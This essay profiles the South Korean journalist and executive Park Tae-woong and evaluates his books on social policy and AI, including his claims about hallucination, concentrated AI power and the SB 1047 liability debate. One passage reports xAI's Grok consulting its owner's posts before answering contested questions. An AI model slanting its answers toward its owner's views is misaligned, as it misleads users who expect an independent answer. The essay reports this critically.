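# Park Tae-woong: Korean journalist, internet executive, Hanbit Media chairman and AI commentator

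## From newspaper reporter to internet executive

Park Tae-woong (박태웅) is a South Korean writer on technology and public policy, and chairman of the publisher Hanbit Media. He is best known for *Waking Up in an Advanced Country*, a book of social criticism, and for a bestselling series of lectures about artificial intelligence for general readers. Before these, he worked for years as a newspaper reporter and then as a founder and executive of internet companies.

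The fullest outline of Park's earlier career comes from 김, in *<오징어 게임>의 현실판, 대입 사회 안전망에서 해법 찾아야*, a 2022 interview in the weekly magazine *Naeil Education* about university admissions, which Park compared to the television drama *Squid Game*. Beside the interview, 김 listed Park's posts in order but dated only one. Two later lecture notices in The Asia Business Daily give parts of the same career: *Gwangsan District in Gwangju to Host Special Lecture by Park Taeung* and *Taeung Park, Chairman of Noksuh Forum, to Give 'AI Lecture' in Jangseong*. The name is common and its spelling varies, but this is the same man, since the Gwangsan notice identifies him as Hanbit's board chairman, the Jangseong notice says he wrote *Waking Up in an Advanced Country*, and 김 reports both.

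| Education or post | 김 | Gwangsan notice | Jangseong notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business degree, Seoul National University | yes | – | yes |
| Reporter, the Hankyoreh | yes | – | – |
| Founder, Intizen (1999) | yes | – | – |
| Head of management support, AhnLab | yes | – | – |
| Chief executive, Jamus | yes | – | – |
| Vice president, Empas | yes | yes | – |
| Vice president, Open Cyber University | yes | yes | yes |
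| Vice president, KTH | yes | yes | yes |

The agreement between the three accounts is slightly weaker evidence than the table suggests. Lecture hosts usually print the biography the speaker sends, so all three accounts may come from Park's own résumé. In that case, we could use the notices to catch a mistake by 김 but not one by Park. Still, the accounts don't conflict, and the posts were senior enough that many former colleagues could have disputed a false claim.

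### The Hankyoreh and Intizen

After earning his business degree, Park became a reporter at the Hankyoreh, a left-leaning national daily. Journalists who had lost their jobs under South Korea's military governments founded the paper in 1988 with money from tens of thousands of small shareholders. 김 does not say when Park joined or what he covered.

In 1999 he founded Intizen (인티즌), which aimed to be the country's first "hub site". 김 defines this as a site that lets users enter the various sites they need with one ID. Otherwise, someone who read the news on one site, kept a mailbox on another and shopped on a third had to register three times and remember three sets of login details. The closest thing today is the button for signing in to a website with an existing account from a large internet company.

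A portal, the kind of company Park worked for later, gathers search, news, mail and other services in one place and tries to keep visitors there, while a hub provides only a shared entrance to services that other sites run. A hub should be much cheaper to build, since its owner doesn't have to write a mail program or hire news editors. But it depends on other companies agreeing to join, and a large site with millions of registered members has little reason to let a newcomer stand between it and its members.

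It is unclear how far Intizen got with this. 김 says only that Intizen aimed to be first, and does not report how many sites took part, how much revenue it made or when Park left.

김 does report that the founding made Park a talking point in both the press and the start-up world. 김 offers no reason, but the timing probably explains much of it. Heise's *Advancing "News guerrillas"* cites the autobiography of Oh Yeon-ho, who was launching the online newspaper OhmyNews in the same year. Oh recalled an internet craze in 1999, when the government and the media both repeated the slogan "We were late to industrialization, but let's lead in digitalization." The big newspapers mostly responded by putting web editions of their print pages online, whereas Park gave up reporting to start an internet company that was not a newspaper. He was acting on a slogan that his own profession was spreading, and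 other journalists would naturally have noticed. His background at the Hankyoreh, a paper with a reputation for criticising business, may have added to the interest.

### Two posts in computer security

Park next headed the management support office at AhnLab, the antivirus company founded in 1995 by Ahn Cheol-soo, a physician who taught himself programming and later went into politics. In a Korean company, that office typically handles finance, personnel and administration, so the job drew more on Park's business degree than on his reporting. He then became chief executive of Jamus (자무스), a web security firm. 김 is the only source for both posts, and gives no dates or details of what Park did in them.

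### Empas

Park was a vice president (부사장), a rank near the top of a Korean company, at the portal Empas. In 2004, the Korean trade magazine Digital Contents described how portals first used their information and services to build a large and loyal audience, then made money from that traffic through advertising, online shopping and content sales. A portal's income therefore depended on its share of visitors.

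Empas began in 1998 as a search engine, and search was its main strength. The Korea Times recalled in December 2008 that Empas had introduced "natural language search" in 1999, which let people type whole sentences where other engines expected keywords. Someone could ask, for example, which station the trains to Busan leave from. In 2000 and 2001 Empas was the second most popular portal in the country.

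Venture Digest (2003) reported that in May 2003 the company's chief executive, Park Seok-bong (not Park Tae-woong), announced that Empas would become a general portal, because a search-only service had limited room to grow. He planned to add games, message boards, clubs, chat, blogs, a messenger and shopping. He wanted 10 million members and 150 million page views a day by the end of the year. He expected Empas to join Daum and Naver in a "big three", but by late 2005 it was in fifth place.

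Naver was the main reason. Its "knowledge service" let users post questions and edit one another's answers, and The Korea Times credited that service with winning Naver more than 70% of all search queries by the end of 2008. Natural-language search helps people find existing pages, but Naver's users were writing new ones, and each answer gave other people another reason to search there.

Empas found at least one way to try to get around this. In June 2005, it launched a tool that let its users reach content from Naver, Daum and Yahoo Korea, according to Search Engine Watch's *New Korean Search Service Now Available* (2005). The idea seems similar to the one behind Intizen, which was a single entrance to many sites belonging to other companies. However, neither Search Engine Watch nor 김 connects Park with the tool, and he may not have been at Empas at the time.

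In any case it did not close the gap. Naver's operator, NHN, had sales of 166.3 billion won in 2003, according to Digital Contents. By 2006 its sales were almost three and a half times as high, at 573.4 billion won, and its operating profit was 229.6 billion won, or 40% of sales, according to Kim (2007) in *‘Republic of Naver’ Builds Up*. SK Communications, which already owned the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, bought Empas in October 2006 to check Naver's rise. It later dropped the Empas name, and from 1 March 2009 it sent Empas users to Nate and moved their blogs to two of its other services. When it announced the closure, it had not yet decided what to do with Empas's online communities.

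The Asia Business Daily confirms that Park was a vice president of Empas but, like 김, gives neither his dates nor his duties. He joined after founding one company and working at two others, and presumably left before the site closed in 2009. For most of that period Naver was widening its lead, so he was more likely there during Empas's decline than at its peak.

### Open Cyber University and KTH

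Between his jobs at the two portal companies, Park was vice president (부총장) of Open Cyber University, which teaches degree courses online. This was a post in academic administration, as deputy to the university's president, rather than a corporate rank. All three accounts include the post, but none dates it or describes his work there.

His last executive post on the list was vice president of KTH, an internet subsidiary of KT, the former state telephone company. KTH entered the portal business late, opening Paran on 17 July 2004 in a market that 신 (2004), in *인터넷 포털 시작됐다*, already considered saturated. 신 presented the launch as part of an invasion by big companies. KT and SK Telecom, which together dominated Korean telecommunications, were using Paran and Nate respectively to move into a business that start-ups had built. 신 wondered whether this would be David against Goliath, and thought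 the result would depend on who could offer services that felt distinct.

Paran had a rich parent company, but it failed to win over users who already had a portal they liked. *Daum's dilemma* (Cho, 2012) described a market in which Naver had ranked first and Daum second for a decade. By July 2012, KTH was discarding Paran to become a smartphone app developer, according to The Korea Times' *Domestic apps dream of a second Kakao Talk* (2012).

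The apps did better, at least by KTH's own figures. Its main products were three photo apps under the name Pudding. Pudding Camera came out for the iPhone in July 2010 and for Android in February 2011. Pudding Face Match told users which Korean star they most resembled, and Pudding.to, launched in February 2012, was for sharing pictures. In July 2012 KTH (2012) announced that the three had passed 30 million downloads, with 14 million for the camera, 13.5 million for Face Match and 2.5 million for Pudding.to. KTH also sold paid apps, including a children's iPad title about dinosaurs that it offered worldwide at $3.99.

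These figures come from KTH's own publicity, and some look weaker on closer inspection. KTH said Pudding.to had outpaced Instagram's early growth by reaching a million downloads in a week. But if the total was 2.5 million in late July, the app had added only about 1.5 million in the roughly five months after that first week, so growth had slowed sharply. KTH also reported that the Guardian had judged it the most innovative photo-sharing app ever, whereas The Korea Times quotes the Guardian as calling it "one of the most innovative photo apps ever released." Pudding Camera and Face Match ranked among the free apps in the Korean App Store, so KTH earned nothing from the downloads themselves, and it did not say what the apps earned by other means.

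Pudding.to also had a dangerous competitor in Korea. Kakao Story, a social network built around the messenger KakaoTalk, appeared in March 2012, a month after Pudding.to. KakaoTalk had 50 million subscriptions, and by June Koreans were spending more hours on Kakao Story than on Facebook, according to The Korea Times. KTH had faced the same problem with Paran, whose rival also already had the audience. But an app could find users abroad, which a Korean-language portal could hardly do. Face Match was first among photo apps in China, and KTH released versions in English, Chinese and Japanese.

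It is hard to say how much of this was Park's doing. His vice presidency is one of the best-supported items in the record, but none of the three accounts gives its dates or describes his responsibilities. KTH's announcement of the 30 million downloads mentions the chief executive, Seo Jeong-su, and quotes the Pudding project manager, Yun Se-jeong, but does not mention Park. He therefore cannot safely be credited or blamed for either the Pudding apps or the end of Paran. He did clearly understand the change that KTH was trying to exploit. In the *Naeil Education* interview, he dated the smartphone's arrival in South Korea to December 2009 and listed the digital camera among the devices it had wiped out. KTH released its camera app seven months after that date.

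## Hanbit Media chairman and critic of Korean policy-making

By 2022 Park was chairman of the board (이사회 의장) of Hanbit Media, a Seoul publisher known mainly for computing books, including Korean translations of manuals from the American firm O'Reilly. The *Naeil Education* interview lists this as his current post but does not give a start date.

The English title "chairman" makes Park's job sound bigger than it is, because it translates two Korean titles. The head of a Korean business group is usually a 회장, while Park is an 의장, the person who presides over board meetings. Under Korean company law, the board approves the largest decisions, such as heavy borrowing or the sale of important assets, and supervises the directors who carry them out. Kim Tae-heon has run Hanbit as chief executive since 1993, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Taeheon, CEO of Hanbit Media, Appointed as President*,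 so Hanbit's record as a publisher is mostly his rather than Park's. In February 2021 the Korea Publishers Association, which has 483 member firms, elected Kim its president for two years.

Also in 2021, the South Korean government gave Park the Bronze Tower Order of Industrial Service Merit (동탑산업훈장), the third of five grades in its decoration for service to industry. 김 reports that Park received it for contributing to the development of information and communications. That description is too general to link the award to any one job, but it fits his years in internet companies better than the book of social criticism he published the same year.

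### A country with no one left to copy

The book was 눈 떠보니 선진국, or *Waking Up in an Advanced Country*, from Hanbit's sister imprint Hanbit Biz. It was well timed, as the UN Conference on Trade and Development moved South Korea into its group of developed countries that summer. Yum noted in *Being a developed nation* that this was the first such promotion since the organisation's founding in 1964, and that President Moon Jae-in and the ruling party celebrated it. Other critics soon asked what the new status was worth, including Park Kwon-il (2021) in *What makes a nation "advanced"?*, a column for the Hankyoreh, Park Tae-woong's old newspaper.

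In the 2022 interview, Park Tae-woong said that a truly advanced country knows how to define things. South Korea, he said, recovered from the Korean War to become the world's ninth-largest economy by chasing Japan, the United States and Germany, without asking what it should be doing or why. This works while a country is behind, because the leaders have already shown which industries are worth building. But South Korean shipbuilders, battery makers and chip makers now have some of the best technology in the world, so they have no one left to copy. Park compared catching up to racing on a motorway, where only speed counts, and being in front to standing in a wilderness, where a country must decide where to go and for what purpose.

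Park also complained that the government's economic policy still centred on gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. He granted that an economy needs to grow up to some stage, just as a teenager needs to grow taller, but said people would think a man over thirty was out of his mind if he still judged his progress by his height.

Suh Yonggu, dean of the business school at Sookmyung Women's University, quoted the book in a November 2021 column, *Suddenly an Advanced Country*, whose headline is another translation of the book's title. According to Suh, Park wrote that many social indicators "remain at developing country levels" and that the country needs new indicators to correct the imbalance. Suh called this view "hard to disagree with" and contrasted South Korea's rank in exports (seventh) and military power (sixth) with its suicide rate, its elderly poverty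 and its fertility rate, one of the lowest in the world.

Suh agreed with Park less than he seemed to, though. He wrote that the country's problems "are already well known", and that what it lacked was social trust and "ethical intelligence", meaning that politicians, businesspeople and everyone else should behave better. If Suh is right, South Korea needs only the will to act on its problems, not a long effort to define them. Park argues that the country has skipped defining them. On elderly poverty and suicide I would side with Suh, if only because nobody needs a new concept to see that they are bad.

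Park's argument is stronger for the industries where South Korea leads. In social policy, where the country is behind according to the book, it can still learn from many foreign examples, and Park uses several of them himself.

### Undefined terms and the German example

Park said some ideas were famous in South Korea even though no government document properly defined them. His examples were telemedicine, smart cities and the "fourth industrial revolution" (a popular name for the spread of networked machines, data and AI through the economy).

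Taken literally, Park's complaint about missing definitions goes too far. South Korea's smart city law defines a smart city as a sustainable one that provides services through infrastructure combining construction with information technology. The Medical Service Act describes telemedicine as medical staff using such technology to support other medical staff remotely. But these definitions also show why Park was frustrated. The first would cover almost any modern city and does not identify a problem that a smart city should solve. The second leaves out a doctor treating a patient by video, which is what most people mean by telemedicine and what Korean doctors and governments have argued over for years. His complaint is more convincing as a criticism of unclear purposes than of missing definitions.

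Germany was his model of good policy-making. He said its government, labour and civil society spent a little over two years debating what the fourth industrial revolution was, how it would affect German society and which way the country should go, and then reached agreement. To anyone who thought two years too long in a fast-changing world, he replied that Germany had finished four years earlier and so was four years ahead of South Korea.

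Park did not name the German project in the interview, but his description fits "Work 4.0", a labour ministry consultation. It began with a green paper, a government document that raises questions for public debate, and ended with a white paper, which states the conclusions. The minister, Andrea Nahles, presented the green paper on 22 April 2015, according to the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs' *Green Paper Work 4.0* (2015).

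The green paper, the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs' *Re-Imagining Work* (2015), is close to what Park was asking for. It sets out the facts on a subject, followed by questions that the ministry admitted it could not yet answer. For instance, the ministry reported unemployment of 19% among low-skilled workers, 5% among people with vocational training and 2.5% among graduates. It then asked how the low-skilled could get new opportunities, and which occupations digital technology would change, how and when. In her foreword, Nahles wondered whether a lorry driver might end up watching instruments in his cab, steering several driverless lorries from an office, or out of work. The ministry also rejected the idea that technology dictates the outcome. It wrote that "Technology merely creates new possibilities" and that society has to choose among them.

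Park was also right that the debate was broad. The Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs' *Re-imaging work white paper* describes how the ministry took responses from associations, unions and businesses, held workshops, commissioned academic studies and talked to the public at events including a film festival. The ministry also paid the Berlin Governance Platform to hold two meetings on working time between unions, employers, civil society and academics, and used the results in the white paper. Park left employers out of his list, although they were one of the two sides in the bargain Nahles wanted.

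Park's dates are roughly right. *How to shape the future of work*, a London School of Economics article, puts the white paper in November 2016, after an 18-month dialogue. Job Market Monitor (2018) describes a two-year consultation that ended in March 2017. On either date, Germany had finished at least four years before Park spoke.

Park was wrong that the Germans spent two years defining the fourth industrial revolution, because they already had a definition. The green paper defines "Industry 4.0", the German name for it, in a short margin box as a "highly automated and interconnected industrial production and logistics chain", with a few lines on what it makes possible. The ministry took the term from an existing discussion and asked how people should work in such an economy. A paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, traces the debate back through the government's Digital Agenda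 of August 2014 to a report of March 2013, which had already given unions and employers the main role in shaping digital work.

"Agreement" is also a little strong. Nahles hoped for a "new social compromise", but the white paper was her ministry's own document, and its proposals still had to go through the ordinary political process.

The four-year lead is the weakest part of the comparison. It measures the time since Germany published a white paper, and South Korea was not trying to publish one. The South Korean government was not ignoring the subject, since it set up a presidential committee on the fourth industrial revolution in 2017. Germany was not ahead in the technology itself either, as Suh counts South Korea's internet among the best in the world. To show that the debate helped, Park would need evidence that German workers coped better with automation afterwards, or that German policy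 was better or lasted longer, and he gave none in the interview.

The German case shows that a government can hold a wide public debate on an unsettled technological question and finish it in under two years, which helps answer the objection that such debates take too long. The French AI strategy report *AI for Humanity* also pointed to the German dialogue as an example. Park recommended the German procedure while saying that South Korea has nobody left to copy, but the two positions are consistent because he wanted South Korea to reach its own conclusions. He later applied the same idea to AI policy, and *박태웅의 AI 강의 2025* (recur, 2025), a reader's blog review, singled out his blunt criticism of the government there.

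### Schools and the safety net

Most of the interview was about education, where Park thought South Korea was again working on the wrong problem. Politicians and parents argue endlessly about how to make university admissions fair. Park compared admissions to *Squid Game*, where contestants play children's games and the losers die. Changing the exam rules, he said, is like changing the game, because someone still has to lose and losing is just as bad.

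Kim added that by 2022 there were at least as many university places as applicants, so almost anyone who applied could get in somewhere. If a shortage of places had caused the pressure, the pressure should have faded. It didn't, which suggests students are competing for rank because they fear what happens to people who finish low.

Park wanted to make finishing low less frightening. He proposed building a social safety net first, so that young people could try things, fail and start again, and reforming exams afterwards. He dismissed the demand that universities admit all students on their national exam scores as blaming the finger instead of looking at the moon it points to. When people said the country could not afford universal welfare, he answered that it had a GDP of $30,000 per person and an annual budget of 600 trillion won, and that only three countries in the OECD, a group of mostly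 rich nations, spent less on welfare. He said the Nordic countries had begun building their welfare states when their GDP per person was a few thousand dollars.

The Nordic figure makes his argument look stronger than it is, because a few thousand dollars bought far more in the mid-twentieth century than it does now. But South Korea in 2022 was still much richer than those countries had been, so his basic point about affordability holds. It is less clear that a safety net would end the exam race. Doing badly would do less harm, but the rewards for the top students would be as large as before, so parents who want their child to be a doctor would still have a reason to pay for tutors. More likely, some families would drop out and competition at the top would stay fierce.

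He also complained that what schools taught, from the national curriculum and textbooks to the university entrance exam, suited an industrial society that needed large numbers of standardised workers. The government revised the curriculum only every five to seven years, although the smartphone had changed nearly everything in little more than a decade, and it left the revision to ministry officials and professors. Park said no professor would offer to shrink his own department for the sake of children who will live in a different world, so the process turned into a fight for survival between departments.

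He was also doubtful about the high school credit system, a reform that lets students choose subjects to suit their intended careers. He liked the aim, but expected students to avoid any subject that did not count towards admission, and parents to stop those who tried to take one.

Park wanted the whole country to share a few broad aims, such as logical thinking, mathematical thinking and the ability to learn a new technology alone, while local education offices and schools were free to adjust the details as things changed. This mostly avoids the inconsistency that may seem to arise from praising Germany for two years of talk while attacking South Korea for revising its curriculum too slowly. Teachers would also have more say in policy, because they know the work best.

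On AI lessons, which schools were then introducing, his objection was simply that there were not enough people to teach them. These were his figures in 2022 for the share of the required computing teachers that each region had:

| Region | Share of required teachers |
| --- | --- |
| Seoul, Gyeonggi, Daegu | about 70% |
| Daejeon, Busan, North and South Chungcheong, Jeju | under 50% |
| North Jeolla | under 30% |

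He did not give a source for them. He added that the country's teacher-training colleges had only eight computer education departments, which produced about 200 graduates a year, and that proper AI teaching would be almost impossible unless that rose to at least 500. In the meantime, he wanted these departments to take more transfer students and schools to hire computer engineering graduates as computing teachers. This is the most practical part of the interview and the easiest to check. It also doesn't depend on his larger theory of what it means for a country to be advanced.

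### The "IT sage"

김 introduced Park as a man people call the "IT sage" (IT 현자), without saying who had coined the name. Magazine interviews are bound to introduce their subjects flatteringly, so the label is only modest evidence of fame. It is better evidence that an education magazine asked a former internet executive about university admissions, with a single question on AI near the end. A business-school dean had already based a newspaper column on his book. The interview and the column both appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Park already had readers outside the technology industry when the general public began looking for someone to explain AI.

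## The AI lectures and their arguments

In 2023 Hanbit Biz, which also published *Waking Up in an Advanced Country*, released 박태웅의 AI 강의 (*Park Tae-woong's AI Lectures*), an introduction to AI for people with no technical background. Korean bookshops were stocking more and more guides to ChatGPT at the time. Park's book sold well enough that an enlarged edition, dated 2025, followed on 30 September 2024. A third edition, dated 2026, was out by March 2026.

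He also gave the lectures in person. Jangseong, a rural county in the south-west, advertised one of his talks as an "AI Lecture". The Asia Business Daily called him chairman of the Noksuh Forum in its notice of the talk. *Noksuh* (녹서) is Korean for "green paper", the kind of government document he had admired in Germany.

Some of the praise for the books comes from the publisher, Hanbit Biz, which belongs to the same group as Hanbit Media, whose board Park chairs. The bookseller Librairie Coréenne's page for *Park Tae-woong's AI Lecture 2025* carries the publisher's text, which says readers overwhelmingly chose the first edition over its rivals.

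Outside reviewers were also positive, though less uniformly. 김 (2026), who is not the *Naeil Education* interviewer, praised the series as easy and accurate in *AI 폭주시대, 인간은 어떻게 중심을 잡아야 할까*, a ZDNet Korea review of the third edition, and said Park had played the part of an "AI sage". The blogger recur gave the 2025 edition three stars out of five. He recommended it to beginners and liked its concern for society, but thought that some readers would find it too thick and that its policy proposals were somewhat lacking in detail.

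### The six lectures

The 2025 edition is 420 pages long, more than twice the length of the first. Park opens with six trends. He expected AI to become a kind of operating system, to understand the context of a request, to work as a partner, to handle text, sound and images together, to get cheaper, faster and smaller, and to take physical form as humanoid robots.

In the second lecture he explains how the technology works, and one of his examples is finding a picture of a cat. Nobody can write rules that identify every cat, so engineers show a program many labelled pictures and let it adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions match the labels. A large language model learns from text in a similar way. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts its parameters to predict slightly better.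 After enough repetitions, it can write an essay on a subject that nobody programmed into it.

The third lecture is about whether such a system is intelligent. Park discusses chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering, and distinguishes the ability to speak from the ability to think. The fourth covers harms, including biased training data, copyright and AI's tendency towards monopoly. The fifth covers attempts to set rules for AI, from the Asilomar principles that researchers drew up in 2017 to the European Union's AI Act. The sixth is about South Korea.

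At least one of his figures looks badly wrong. According to the extracts on Librairie Coréenne's page, Park wrote that training ChatGPT reportedly cost 3.7 trillion won, or around $2.7 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training the more powerful GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Altman gave only a lower bound, but Park's figure is more than twenty times higher. It may include the cost of data centres, or it may be a translation error.

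### The forecast for the end of 2025

Park gave a date for his operating-system prediction. He wrote that nearly all software would eventually work with AI, and that by the end of 2025 most software would probably connect to it.

Nobody keeps a register of the world's software, so whether Park was right depends on how programs are counted. He was almost certainly wrong if every program counts equally, because most are old payroll systems, factory controllers, abandoned phone apps and the like, whose owners were never going to rewrite them in the fifteen months after the book came out. If programs are weighted by how much people use them, he was close to right, since by then Windows, Microsoft Office, Google's search engine and the main phone systems all had AI features. For business software, the answer also depends on which AI features count. The research firm Gartner estimated in August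 2025 that under 5% of business applications contained task-specific AI agents, though simpler assistants were much more common.

The comparison with an operating system has proved less accurate than the forecast. A word processor can't run without Windows or a similar system, but it can open documents with its AI assistant switched off. For most of the software that "connected to AI" by the end of 2025, AI was an extra feature.

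김 reports that Park starts the 2026 edition by re-examining all six predictions, asking among other things whether AI replaced the operating system and whether humanoid robots entered factories.

### Can hallucination disappear?

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Park held that the language models of 2024 could not get rid of hallucinations because these were inherent to them. He noted that GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated noticeably less than the original ChatGPT, and he expected the rate to keep falling but never reach zero.

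The good side of the coin is presumably the ability to write sentences that aren't in the training data. A model that could only repeat its sources wouldn't make anything up, but it also couldn't write a new letter or answer a new question.

Part of this has mathematical support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) studied arbitrary facts such as people's birthdays, which no one can work out from a pattern. They showed that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. One appearance is too little for the model to reliably distinguish the correct date from other plausible ones.

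The same paper also shows that "never" is too strong. A program that held a fixed list of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be far less useful than ChatGPT. Kalai and colleagues argue that models continue to hallucinate largely because of how developers grade them. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know someone's birthday does better to guess, which gives it a 1 in 365 chance of a point.

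Results from autumn 2026 fit this account well. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test in which models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. The first three figures below come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026), and the last comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026).

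| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | OpenAI | 59% |

These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. A model that got 60 questions out of 100 right would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 times at a rate of 59%, while at 4% it would give one or two wrong answers and decline 38 times. A model can therefore easily get a low rate by declining often, so someone choosing a model should also look at how many questions it gets right.

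Two years after Park wrote, no model in the table had reached zero, so his prediction holds to that extent. But "two sides of a coin" suggests a fixed drawback of using any language model, whereas the spread from 4% to 59% among leading models suggests that developers have a lot of control over the rate. The rate is not guaranteed to fall steadily either, since one of the strongest models on the market has the highest. His practical advice that ordinary readers should check a model's answers was sound and still is.

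### The "unelected super elite"

Park's second argument is that a small group of people runs the main AI projects and the public takes on their ideas without noticing. He wrote that this "unelected super elite" might therefore monopolise ideology as well as technology, and gave this as another reason international rules were urgent. He evidently still thinks so, because 김 reports that the 2026 edition examines in detail the intellectual background of the people leading OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

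He named three schools of thought:

- Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for it is more robust for institutions than for individual action.
- Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members are longtermists, but many others work on malaria or farm animals.
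- Effective accelerationism is a looser movement that grew up online from 2022. Its followers believe that faster technological progress, especially in AI, is the best way to improve human life, and that slowing it down does harm.

Lumping these together as the ideology of an elite hides a serious disagreement about regulating AI, and the public can't be absorbing both sides from the same monopoly. Many longtermists and effective altruists fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, so they want governments to regulate it. Accelerationists mostly see such regulation as the danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is close to their position, wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths.

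The word "unelected" seems to come from one side of this quarrel, the open letter of March 2023 that Park describes. In the letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others called for a pause in large AI experiments and said that unelected tech leaders should not make such decisions. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of the AI industry replied at once that the letter rested on longtermism, which they called dangerous, and that it ignored the harm AI was already doing to workers and minorities. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months after signing.

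The remaining question is whether concentrated power is enough to support Park's conclusion. Part of his case is solid. He points out that OpenAI stopped disclosing the size, training data and training methods of its models with GPT-4. Without those details, outsiders can't check whether the training was slanted. (In August 2025 OpenAI did release two models that anyone can download, but not their training data.) An owner's opinions have also reached users in at least one clear case. In July 2025 people noticed that xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial subjects.

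But this supports public oversight in general more than it supports international rules. A national competition authority can break up or restrain a monopoly. A government can also pay for an alternative, as South Korea is doing with its project to develop home-grown foundation models, which Park covers in the 2026 edition. One large market may even set rules for everyone. recur notes that Park himself discusses the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European law worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper to run than several. To show that only international rules will do, Park would need to show that the dangers cross borders and that companies can escape national rules by moving. Such dangers may well exist, but the size of the elite doesn't show that they do.

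Accountability may be a better focus than the leaders' philosophy, since a rule that holds a company responsible for damage works the same whether its founder is a longtermist or an accelerationist. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but its position paper takes a similar view. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism about superintelligence both hinder AI governance, and that discussion should focus on who is accountable for the systems.

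### Science fiction and liability

Park's third argument is that AI companies sometimes call for regulation and announce commitments of their own, but back away when a law would put the burden on them. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won the Nobel Prize in physics shortly after the book came out. Hinton had argued that if the dangers really are science fiction, companies should not mind being responsible for preventing them.

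The line comes from a letter that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and legal scholar Lawrence Lessig sent to California's political leaders in August 2024 in support of SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and would have let the state's attorney general sue developers who broke the rules.

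A company could sincerely think the dangers imaginary and still object to SB 1047. The argument is logical about liability, since a company liable only for disasters that cannot happen will never pay anything, but the bill would also have cost developers money if nothing went wrong. They would have paid for the plans and audits every year, and for lawyers to work out what "reasonable care" meant for a technology nobody fully understood. Anyone releasing an open model would also have had to worry about what strangers might do with it after modifying it.

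Wiener partly addressed that objection in mid-August by accepting amendments that mostly limited the attorney general's penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. This brought the bill closer to the pure liability that Hinton's point is about. Anthropic, which had asked for such changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it too, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did not.

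OpenAI's reply shows the other limit of the argument. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that the federal government should regulate the most powerful models, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He did not call the dangers science fiction, and could hardly have done so after Altman signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and his co-signatories were answering investors who had dismissed the dangers. Park's own complaint about companies that ask for regulation and then resist it is a stronger criticism of OpenAI than the line he quoted.

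Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, the day before the official publication date of Park's book. He objected that it covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

This argument is also in some tension with Park's attack on the elite. SB 1047 would have done what he wanted, but one of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The center had received much of its money from a foundation close to effective altruism, one of the movements Park was warning about.

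### Advice to the Korean government

Park's last lecture is about how to avoid waking up in a backward country, a play on the title of his first book. Librairie Coréenne lists one of its sections as "A society that does not define justice", which is probably a mistranslation. The Korean word 정의 means both "justice" and "definition", and Park has long complained about a society that does not define things. He also cited Canada's government as an example, along with an American programme that gives university researchers computing power and data they could not otherwise afford.

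He was most alarmed about science. He wrote that fewer than half of Korean universities still had even one basic science department, and that talented students assumed they would go abroad for a doctorate. He warned that if the government kept the habits of a latecomer, South Korea might soon become a developing country again. The government had cut its research budget by about 15% for 2024. Still, a return to developing status was unlikely, because South Korea spends a larger share of its GDP on research than almost any other country, mostly through its companies.

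Three months after the book came out, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires the government to produce a national AI plan every three years and to support research, training data and data centres. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Operators of "high-impact" AI must manage risks and keep a human in charge. The law defines high-impact AI as systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, have extra safety duties.

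The Act gives Park much of what he asked for on research and computing power. Its definition of high-impact AI is also better than those he criticized in 2022, because it names the harm the law is meant to prevent. He got very little on liability. The largest fine, 30 million won (about $20,000), would not change the behaviour of any company able to train a model of that size. The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

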